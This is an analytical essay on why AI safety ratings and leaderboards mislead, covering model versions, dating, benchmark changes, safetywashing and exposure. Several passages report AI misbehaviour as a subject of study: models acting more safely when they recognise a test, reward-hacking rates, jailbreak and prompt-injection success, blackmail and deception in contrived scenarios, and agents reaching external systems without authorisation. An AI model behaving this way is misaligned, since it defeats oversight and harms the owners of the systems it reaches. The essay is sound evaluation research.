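More often, several systems share a name. Since June 2025 Anthropic has offered Claude Gov models to American national security agencies, and according to the Future of Life Institute these "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.86 for refusing harmful requests on AIR-Bench is therefore weak evidence of what Claude refuses to do for an intelligence agency.

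In January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress real people in photographs, xAI announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The institute cites later reporting that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and share them on X. Anyone rating "Grok" that month would have had to specify whether they meant the account or the app.

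A publisher can also add its own safeguards to a model. Prompt injection succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. On December 2, 2026, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for the same model with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of one of its products. If the protected version does much better, the model will have two very different rates on the same benchmark, and reporters will have to say which one they are quoting.

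Testers often use preview versions, too. The HELM Safety results for Google and Alibaba come from "Gemini-3.1-pro-preview" and "Qwen3.6-max-preview". A developer can change a preview before the final release, so the final model needs its own test.

### The same name on a different day

The best-known study of this problem is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It tested the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions.

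| Share of sensitive questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, with a jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Ranking the models by how seldom they answered the plain questions would have put GPT-3.5 first in March and GPT-4 first in June. The June gap of three questions out of 100 could be due to chance, but the March gap is too large for that. GPT-4's improvement under attack is also much too large to be due to chance.

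Some of the other changes they found were less important than they looked. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as part of the program. As with Gemini's zero on BBQ, a change in answer format looked like a change in ability.

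In that study OpenAI had replaced the model, but technical faults can also change a product's answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced poor answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run it. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16% of requests in the worst hour. The results of a benchmark run in that hour would have reflected the fault as well as the model.

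A safety score for an open-weight model may not apply to the version customers use, even though the developer publishes the exact weights. Most customers pay another company to run the model, and that company may compress it to save money or set it up differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The test doesn't show whether those 11 were less safe.

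Some versions are withdrawn before anyone can rate them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users too much, and withdrew it within days. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI cites this as an example of how quickly it can restore an older version. Quick rollbacks are good for users, but anyone who tested the new version during those days could not have published the results before it was withdrawn.

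### Five dates

Five dates show how old a rating is. They normally come in this order:

$$\text{model release} \le \text{test run} \le \text{retrieval} \le \text{evidence cut-off} \le \text{publication}.$$

The retrieval date is the day the compiler copies a result from another organization's leaderboard. The next table gives the five dates for the benchmark results in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index.

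| Date | Summer 2026 AI Safety Index |
|---|---|
| Model release | Different for each model |
| Test run | Not in the benchmark tables |
| Retrieval | May 14 for TrustLLM, May 15 for the Risk Index, May 31 for HELM Safety and AIR-Bench |
| Evidence cut-off | June 3 |
| Publication | July 7 |

The benchmark results were therefore at least 37 to 54 days old on publication day and more than six months old by early December.

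The benchmark tables leave out the date of each test run, which matters most, but other dates narrow it down. The "2512" in "Mistral-large-2512" stands for December 2025, so TrustLLM could have tested that model any time from December to the middle of May. DeepSeek released V4 after the institute had used an April 11 ranking to choose which companies to include, so TrustLLM's V4 result was about a month old at most when the institute retrieved it. The two results are in the same row of the table, though the Mistral result could be four months older.

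Retrieval dates can be wrong as well. The index's bibliography lists October 3, 2025 as the date the institute accessed the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, while the grading sheet lists May 15, 2026. The second date must be right for these results, because V4 didn't exist in October. The first is probably left over from the previous edition.

A model can also have more than one release date. OpenAI announced a preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners on June 26 and opened the model to everyone on July 9. The index came out between those dates, so GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's latest model at publication only if the preview doesn't count as a release.

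The cut-off applies to the evidence behind the grades but not to everything in the report. According to the institute's web page, the index excludes events after June 3, yet the report's introduction discusses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June and the US government suspended within days. NDTV dates the government's restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model to June 12 and their end to June 30, so that whole dispute took place between the cut-off and publication. Readers of the introduction could reasonably assume that Anthropic's grade takes the dispute into account.

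The panel's knowledge has no sharp cut-off either. Reviewers received their grading sheets on June 3 and graded afterwards, so they could have seen June news that came out after the sheets' cut-off. Nothing suggests that this changed a grade.

### What the companies released next

The table shows how quickly the five American companies in the index moved on from the models in it.

| Company | Model in the index | Later models include |
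|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 (June), then Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 (July), then GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash, then Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
| xAI | Grok 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 | Grok 4.5 (July), then Grok 4.7 |

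Two weeks after publication, every company in the table except Google DeepMind had a newer model than the one the institute's panel had looked at. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about 19 weeks, with GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in between. That is a new version roughly every six weeks, less time than passed between the index's first benchmark retrieval and its publication.

The institute published earlier editions in July and December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the second on December 2. The institute's page for the index lists no Winter 2026 edition, so the July 2026 grades seem to be the latest.

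Ratings of companies should age more slowly than scores of models, because companies change things like their whistleblowing policies less often than they release models. At the top of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the same three places in both of the last two editions, and none of their scores moved by more than 0.07. The rest of the table was much less stable. For the eight companies in both editions, Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.64, so 5 of the 28 pairs changed order in seven months.

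A developer's scores can change quickly from one model to the next. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* compares developers on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. Google does worst of the companies the article names, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. But Gray Swan's page also lists the newer Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%. The article then gives Gemini 4 Argon one of the lowest rates for prompt injection, 2.3%. Readers could conclude that Google's models cheat often but resist attackers well, when the two figures belong to different models.

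The tracker's press release also no longer matches the tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI have the lowest cheating rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, but Neon's 8.0% is lower than the highest of those five rates. The five include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, while the tracker's newest reports are for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%. The 0.7% in the press release could belong to an older Astra, another of the five models, or an earlier measurement of GPT-6.2 Astra.

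Even the tracker has an unlabeled date on its front page, where "Nov 17, 2026" appears beside GPT-6.2 Astra. This could be the day OpenAI released the model or the day Gray Swan published its report. Readers need the measurement date, which Gray Swan gives on each chart.

### Three Groks in one column

The index also mixes model versions within one edition. Four companies have the same model throughout the sections on risk assessment and current harms. Meta also has only one model, but no benchmark results. The models used for the other four companies are less consistent.

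| Company | Risk assessment | Benchmark results | Fine-tuning, watermarks and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly from a report on Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1 | GLM 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen3.6-max-preview | Qwen 3.5 Max |

xAI's grades therefore describe a Grok that never existed, with the safety evaluations of version 4.1, the test scores of 4.3 and the privacy settings of 4.2. The document behind its risk assessment dates from November 17, 2025, more than six months before the cut-off. If xAI published nothing comparable for Grok 4.3, then a low grade is fair, because testing an old model and releasing a new one is poor practice. If it did publish something, the panel graded the wrong document.

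Using evidence from an older model is risky even when the versions are close. The institute takes some of its evidence on Google from a report on Gemini 3 Pro, but in Google's own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. Some links go to pages about even older models. The entries on the open weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 link to pages for DeepSeek's R1 and GLM-4.6, and the entry on image watermarks under GPT-5.5 is about DALL·E 3, an image generator.

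The best defence of this is that the index grades companies, and a company's habits show across several models. That argument holds for whistleblowing or policy, where the model version hardly matters. It is weaker for risk assessment, which the institute says should look at companies' "current flagship models", and for benchmark results, which apply to only one snapshot of a model.

For Meta, the institute left cells empty where it had no benchmark results for the current model, Muse Spark, instead of filling them with results for the older Llama 4. The panel therefore had no evidence about Muse Spark on four of the nine indicators for current harms. Leaving the cells empty was the better choice, because a Llama score under the heading "Muse Spark" would have hidden the missing results from readers. But Meta's D- for current harms must therefore rest on the other five indicators, such as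 privacy, incidents and military use, so it is not a verdict on how Muse Spark behaves in tests.

### When the yardstick changes

The same model can also get a different score when the test changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' capabilities, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on one version of its Intelligence Index and 53 on a later one. If a rival then scored 57 on the later version, readers who remembered the 61 would think the rival was behind, when it was 4 points ahead on the only version both had taken.

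If a system goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ while the yardstick goes from $y_1$ to $y_2$, the change in the score has two parts:

$$s(x_2,y_2) - s(x_1,y_1) = \underbrace{[s(x_2,y_2) - s(x_1,y_2)]}_{\text{system}} + \underbrace{[s(x_1,y_2) - s(x_1,y_1)]}_{\text{yardstick}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 50 on the old version of a test and its successor scores 55 on the new version, an apparent gain of 5 points. If the old model scores only 42 on the new version, the successor is actually 13 points better and the test has become 8 points harder. Separating the two effects requires $s(x_1, y_2)$, the old model's score on the new version, which means paying for an additional run.

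A publisher can avoid the problem by never changing the test. The institute's HELM Safety results still come from version 1.0, which Stanford launched in 2024, so scores from different years are easier to compare. But a public test gets easier to prepare for as it ages, since its items can end up in developers' training data. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Its prompt injection benchmark has still reached version 2.0, so old and new results on that test also need version labels.

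### What the index's trend can mean

The Future of Life Institute says it holds its indicators "largely stable" so that the index can show how each company changes. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 it kept 35 indicators and added two, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It also added one company, Mistral, and the panel lost two reviewers and gained one. Each of these changes affects the trend differently.

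Adding Mistral lowered the industry average without changing any other company's score. The average fell from 1.56 for eight companies to 1.27 for nine, but for the eight companies in both editions it fell only to 1.39. Mistral's addition therefore accounts for about 0.12 of the apparent drop of 0.28.

The two new indicators explain little of xAI's large fall. Both belong to current harms, where xAI's record on sexual images would count against it, but xAI already had an F there in Winter 2025. An F covers only scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so even a drop from the top of that range to the bottom would account for less than 0.12 of the 0.52 that xAI's overall score lost. The larger falls came in governance and information sharing, in the first edition for which xAI didn't return the institute's survey. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the missing survey answers rather than worse safety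 practices, although refusing to answer is a fair reason to lose points for information sharing.

A stricter panel would lower everyone's score. Comparing each company's change with the average change removes any shift that affects all of them equally.

| Company | Change in score | Change compared with the average of −0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | +0.13 |
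| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.39 |

Meta's rise and the falls of xAI and DeepSeek are large on either measure, so they probably reflect something about the companies or the evidence they provided. OpenAI did better than average, even though its grade has a downward arrow. The adjustment can't correct for a new reviewer who is harsh on some companies and lenient on others. It also hides any real change across the whole industry, such as the retreat from promises to pause development, which the panel criticised at all four leading companies.

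The institute could settle much of this with almost no extra work. It has the grades of the six reviewers who served on both panels and could publish a trend based on those alone. The new indicators are harder to remove because reviewers grade whole domains, but the other five domains gained no indicators, and the institute could report a separate trend for them.

### Keeping ratings current

The simplest remedy is to test a dated snapshot and print its full name. OpenAI sells some models under names such as "gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14", and anyone can rerun the same prompts on that version while it remains available. But most people use whatever version the chatbot currently runs, which can differ from every dated one. A careful tester would test both, which doubles the cost of testing.

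Developers also retire dated snapshots. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI planned to shut down that same version of GPT-4.1 nano in October 2026. After a shutdown, outsiders can't run the old model on a new test, so they can't measure how much of any later change in scores comes from the change in the test. Developers could give independent testers access to retired models for a few years, which would take some computing time but let others check claims that a new model is safer than the last. Open-weight models remain testable because anyone with a copy can keep running them.

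Re-testing every old model soon becomes expensive. Gray Swan has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, so a complete grid would have 1,326 results, far more than it has. The chemical and biological tests cover 54 models each, and the reward-hacking test covers 20. A cheaper method is to re-run a few old models, the *anchors*, whenever the test changes. If five anchors all lose about 8 points, a reader can treat 8 points as the effect of the new version. If one loses 2 and another loses 15, no single correction will work, and the publisher should start a new table.

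Ratings can also be given expiry dates. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings for new cars in Europe, marks its star ratings as expired after about six years. Two re-tests show why. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because Euro NCAP's requirements had become much stricter while Fiat went on selling largely the same car. The Renault Zoe went from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021, both because the requirements had risen and because Renault had fitted a side airbag that no longer protected the head.

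Six years would be far too long for an AI model's rating to remain valid, but the right period is hard to determine. A fixed period of three months would be easy to understand, though it would have been too long for GPT-5.5 and too short for Mistral Large. Letting a rating expire when the developer replaces the model would match actual releases better, but developers could then escape a bad score by releasing a slightly changed model under a new number. It would also have emptied much of the index's benchmark tables within weeks. The best compromise is probably to keep showing the old score, labelled "expired", until there is a new one, so that a developer can't remove a bad result without taking the test again.

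An expiry date matters most when nobody is left to update the rating. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch was last updated on September 15, 2025. Nearly nine months later, the Future of Life Institute used the project's list of safety research, adding newer papers and companies that the project hadn't covered. This was sensible because a list of published papers stays correct as it ages, even though it becomes incomplete.

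In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version that weakened its promise to pause, a change the institute wants it to reverse. AI Lab Watch's last update came five months earlier, so its assessment of Anthropic doesn't reflect the change. A visitor could give the company credit for a commitment it has since weakened. One person can't be expected to maintain a rating forever, but they could quickly add a line at the top giving the date of the last update and warning that the assessments may be out of date.

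Archiving is the easiest remedy. Live boards overwrite their old results, so a claim that was true in May can be impossible to check by December. When the institute chose its companies, it saved a public copy of the capability ranking from April 11. It also prints in full the benchmark scores it used, with a retrieval date for each table, so readers can still redo the arithmetic now that the boards have changed. Doing this for every edition takes only some storage space and a willingness to leave old mistakes public.

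## What a high rank says about safety in use

Suppose a rating is up to date, its arithmetic is right, and the gap between models A and B is too large to be noise. Someone who picks A because it looks safer still relies on an argument with several steps:

1. A ranks above B.
2. The tests cover the harms that matter.
3. Models behave in use as they do in tests.
4. A and B have similar *exposure*, meaning that similar people use them about equally often for similar things.
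5. So using A leads to less harm than using B.

The published table establishes only the first step. A can be the better choice even if the next three aren't exactly true, so it helps to ask how far off they can be before that changes.

### Harms that no test covers

Suppose model B causes 100 units of harm, the tests cover the kinds that make up half of it, and model A causes 30% less harm of those kinds. A then causes 35 units of the tested kinds, compared with B's 50. The two would be equally harmful overall if A caused 30% more harm of the untested kinds than B. If the tests covered only a fifth of B's harm, 7.5% more would be enough.

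The Future of Life Institute quotes one of its own reviewers, who called the index's current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute lists psychosis linked to chatbots, self-harm, wrongful deaths and effects on education among the harms beyond what benchmarks capture, and it treats benchmark performance as "a floor". On that reading, a good score isn't enough to accept a model, though a bad score is a reason to reject it.

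OpenAI has some of the strongest benchmark results in the index, but reviewers also pointed to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, which alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. None of the four benchmark suites simulates months of conversation with a distressed teenager, so their scores could not have established whether ChatGPT was safe for such a user.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classed 170 (81%) as tests for risks that researchers already understand, with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of familiar risks, and only two test for unforeseen risks. In 143 benchmarks, the model gets one message and gives one reply. Only 72 include a statement of the risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as trends,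 not precise measurements.

Raters can reasonably reply that the share of benchmarks testing for a type of failure does not measure the share of harm it causes. Crash tests also use a few standard collisions, and they are useful because most real collisions resemble them. If familiar failures cause most of the harm from chatbots, it makes sense for most tests to look for them. Fixed prompts also make it possible to compare models. The argument is weaker for agents, because every new tool an agent can use creates failures that nobody had a reason to test for last year.

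The published scores only weakly support another argument raters could make, that a developer careful enough to do well on the tested harms is probably careful about the others. The average correlation between the six tests in the Risk Index is about 0.33, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another, let alone of safety from a harm that none of them measures.

### Tests that cover a harm in name

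A test named after a harm can also measure that harm poorly. Yu and colleagues call safety scores proxies for proxies: someone turns an abstract idea such as "toxicity" into a set of prompts, then turns the replies into a number. Halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a striking example in R-Judge, a test that asks a model which of 571 stored records of agents' actions are unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

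$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe gives a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, at 0.89. But it resisted only about a third of the hidden instructions in InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. It may have scored well on AgentHarm largely because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

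A criminal will do less damage with an incompetent agent, but that protection disappears when someone gives the agent better tools or clearer instructions. An agent that refuses harmful requests might still refuse after either change. A buyer therefore needs to know whether incompetence or refusal produced the score.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* is meant to rate the benchmarks themselves by checking them against 57 ways a benchmark can fail. On a scale where 1 is the most reliable, the 26 entries score between 0.115 and 0.706, with a median of 0.36. These ratings would be useful alongside any leaderboard, but the page replaces the entries' names with codes and labels them as AI models.

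### Capability in disguise

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They proposed a way to detect it:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and convert each benchmark to z-scores.
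2. Find the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. For chat models it captured 71% of the variance.
3. Give each model a capability score by applying those weights to its results.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer.

The last step uses only the two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties among $n$ models,

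$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, they found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
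|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with enough information | Answering questions about social groups correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, with too little information | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Machiavelli | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

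More capable models tend to be better at knowing what is right, but they are no more likely to do it. The two BBQ rows matter for HELM Safety because its BBQ score combines ambiguous questions with easier ones, so part of the score measures reading comprehension. The benchmark's creators included the easier questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the easier questions as evidence of safety.

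A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which benefits patients however the developer achieved it. The main problem with safetywashing is that it lets a developer that has only built a bigger model take credit for safety work. It misleads buyers when the same capability also increases a danger that the test ignores, such as hacking. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

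Later studies have found relationships ranging from negative to positive. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score and compared it with results outside the safety benchmarks. The score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the results were too uncertain to tell whether it had really changed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

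In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same developer, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that follow instructions better also act more safely when they use a computer over many steps. That comparison leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so a model can't appear safe through incompetence, as it might on AgentHarm.

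These results partly support the use of safety leaderboards. Capability doesn't closely predict safety, so buyers can't assume the most capable model is the safest, and they can learn something new from a separate safety score.

### Models that recognise a test

The third step in the argument, that models behave in use as they do in tests, fails if a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on an attempt to train OpenAI's models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

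A ranking goes wrong only if this affects models unequally. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the test items as tests, fails on a share $u_T$ of those, and fails on a share $u_D$ of the rest. Its measured failure rate is

$$a\,u_T + (1-a)\,u_D.$$

Model A recognises 80% of the test items as tests. It fails on 1% of those and 8% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 2.4%. Model B recognises 30% and fails on 3% of those and 4% of the rest, for an overall rate of 3.7%. A ranks first because its overall rate is lower, but if neither model mistakes real use for a test, A will fail 8% of the time in use and B 4%.

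Models seem able to tell tests from ordinary use, though not reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one, was above 0.7 on all six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models "know" they are in a test, since a classifier could succeed by picking up differences in length or format between the two sets of prompts.

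In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could detect tests better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.714. They describe good behaviour under test conditions as an optimistic upper bound on good behaviour in use. They also found that a model's ability to detect tests predicts little about how much its behaviour changes or how easily its developer can control the effect. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. Simply subtracting points for test awareness therefore wouldn't correct a leaderboard's scores.

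The best evidence in the raters' favour comes from developers who have tried to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic suppressed that model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but most other results hardly changed. Anthropic suggests that noticing a contrived situation may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also help against real attackers. Thezvi agrees that the effect on the results is small so far.

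Developers can also compare tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often Beam says that it is being tested. Except in the jailbreak test, Beam says so about as often in the developer's safety tests as in ordinary use, which suggests that most of those tests look fairly realistic to it. The report adds that Beam could be aware of a test without saying so. Outside raters can't make this comparison because they have no access to users' conversations.

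The UK AI Security Institute checks whether models can tell they are being tested, alongside its other tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. Public leaderboards could add a similar check for awareness, at least for open-weight models.

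Real use can also differ from a test in ways unrelated to recognition. Li and colleagues note that when an agent has worked for a long time, its software may summarise the earlier conversation to save space and silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the model's input exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A benchmark with short prompts would miss both effects.

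A failure in a test is usually better evidence than a pass, because it shows that a model can behave badly, while a pass shows only that the model behaved well in the scenarios tested. According to Axios, Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, told a UN conference that AI systems were blackmailing, deceiving and launching nuclear weapons in tests, and called these "big, flashing red warning lights". Contrived scenarios may exaggerate how often models would do such things in use.

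Results on one safety test do sometimes predict results on another. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Still, we would expect this correlation if refusal were a fairly stable tendency that doesn't depend on the exact test.

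### Tuning to the leaderboard

Developers also know the tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

Selecting the best of several results raises a score even if the versions are equally good. If each of $N$ versions has the same true score $\mu$ and independent random errors with a standard error of $\sigma$, the expected best score is

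$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The standard error on HELM Safety is roughly 0.004, so the best of 27 equally safe versions would beat its true score by about 0.008. That is twice the lead that puts Qwen in first place. The boost would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same items, as versions of one model probably would. HELM Safety's tests are public, so any developer could run them privately as often as it liked, and the published scores can't show whether one did.

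The team behind Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the study, saying that any developer could ask for tests and that a company that submits more models isn't treating its rivals unfairly. Another reply is that new votes after release correct a lucky start. A safety leaderboard can get the same benefit by choosing the version first, then testing it on items that nobody has used before. This removes the luck but not any advantage from training on similar items.

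Training to the test can make a model safer in use. If a developer trains its model to refuse the kinds of requests in HarmBench, this protects people when real attackers ask for similar things. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects many benchmark failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score misleads when the training works only on the wording in the test, or when the model learns to refuse everything that sounds dangerous. Private test items help detect the first problem, and a test such as XSTest helps detect the second.

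### Unequal exposure

Benchmarks consist largely of requests that few users make. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real conversations. They illustrate this with a public collection of chatbot conversations and Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench. The last column below is a recalculation of their results.

| Kind of request | Share refused | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
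|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(Yu and colleagues give about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from their own inputs. They may have swapped the two rows.)

The failure rates differ by a factor of nine and the estimated numbers of failures by a factor of about 800. The estimate depends on real requests being as dangerous as those in the test, which is doubtful, since many people ask about violence for harmless reasons such as writing a history essay. It also doesn't account for severity, and eleven bad replies about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 pieces of erotica.

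A model that fails on 10% of harmful prompts will fail in far fewer than 10% of its conversations, because most people never send it a harmful prompt. Benchmark failure rates therefore can't be lower bounds on the failure rate per conversation, though Yu and colleagues also suggest treating them as lower bounds on risk in use.

In a second example from the same review, Yu and colleagues compared how whole chatbot products respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because ChatGPT's estimated reach was 59% and Claude's was 3%.

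That factor of 14 compares total burdens, which would help a health department decide which company to call first. Someone choosing a chatbot, such as a parent, needs to know the harm per conversation. Dividing each burden by the estimated number of conversations gives 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (15,900 over 46,200) and about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 (1,200 over 2,300), so Claude's replies fell further short on average. These numbers aren't very reliable, because they come from an illustration whose AI evaluator agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, and the estimate for Gemini doesn't match its listed reach.

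Exposure also differs because people choose products for their reputation. If cautious companies buy the top-ranked model and careless ones buy the cheapest, the top-ranked model will cause less harm in use partly because its customers are cautious. If the top-ranked model is also the best at programming, customers may give it passwords and access to their servers, which would make each failure more harmful.

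### The leaders' incidents

Within weeks of the July 2026 index, Anthropic and OpenAI, which it ranked first and second, both disclosed that their agents had reached external systems without authorisation. Both companies said this happened during tests of the agents' security skills, not during work for customers.

The ranking may not have captured the risk. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI had a broader set of evaluations and varied outside testers, but the agents got out during evaluations. The more a company tests dangerous skills, the more chances its agents have to use them on someone else's computers, unless it isolates the tests properly. The four benchmark suites don't measure whether an agent stays within the systems it is allowed to use.

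The institute's written findings were a better warning than its grades. The institute warns that companies have examined too little the risks of using their own models internally, and notes that external testing of OpenAI's models finished only after a period of broad internal use. It also mentions an earlier incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission.

The other reading is that the companies that test the most and disclose the most will always report more incidents. If a company runs its agents for $T$ hours with a true rate of $\lambda$ incidents per hour, notices a share $d$ of them and discloses a share $q$ of those, the expected number of public incidents is

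$$R = T\,\lambda\,d\,q.$$

Suppose company A runs agents for 10 million hours with one incident per million hours, notices 80% of them and discloses all of those. The public will hear of eight. Company B runs agents for 2 million hours with three incidents per million hours, notices 20% of them and discloses half of those. The public will probably hear of one or none, although B's agents are three times as dangerous per hour. Hospitals have the same problem, because those that screen more patients for blood clots find more clots.

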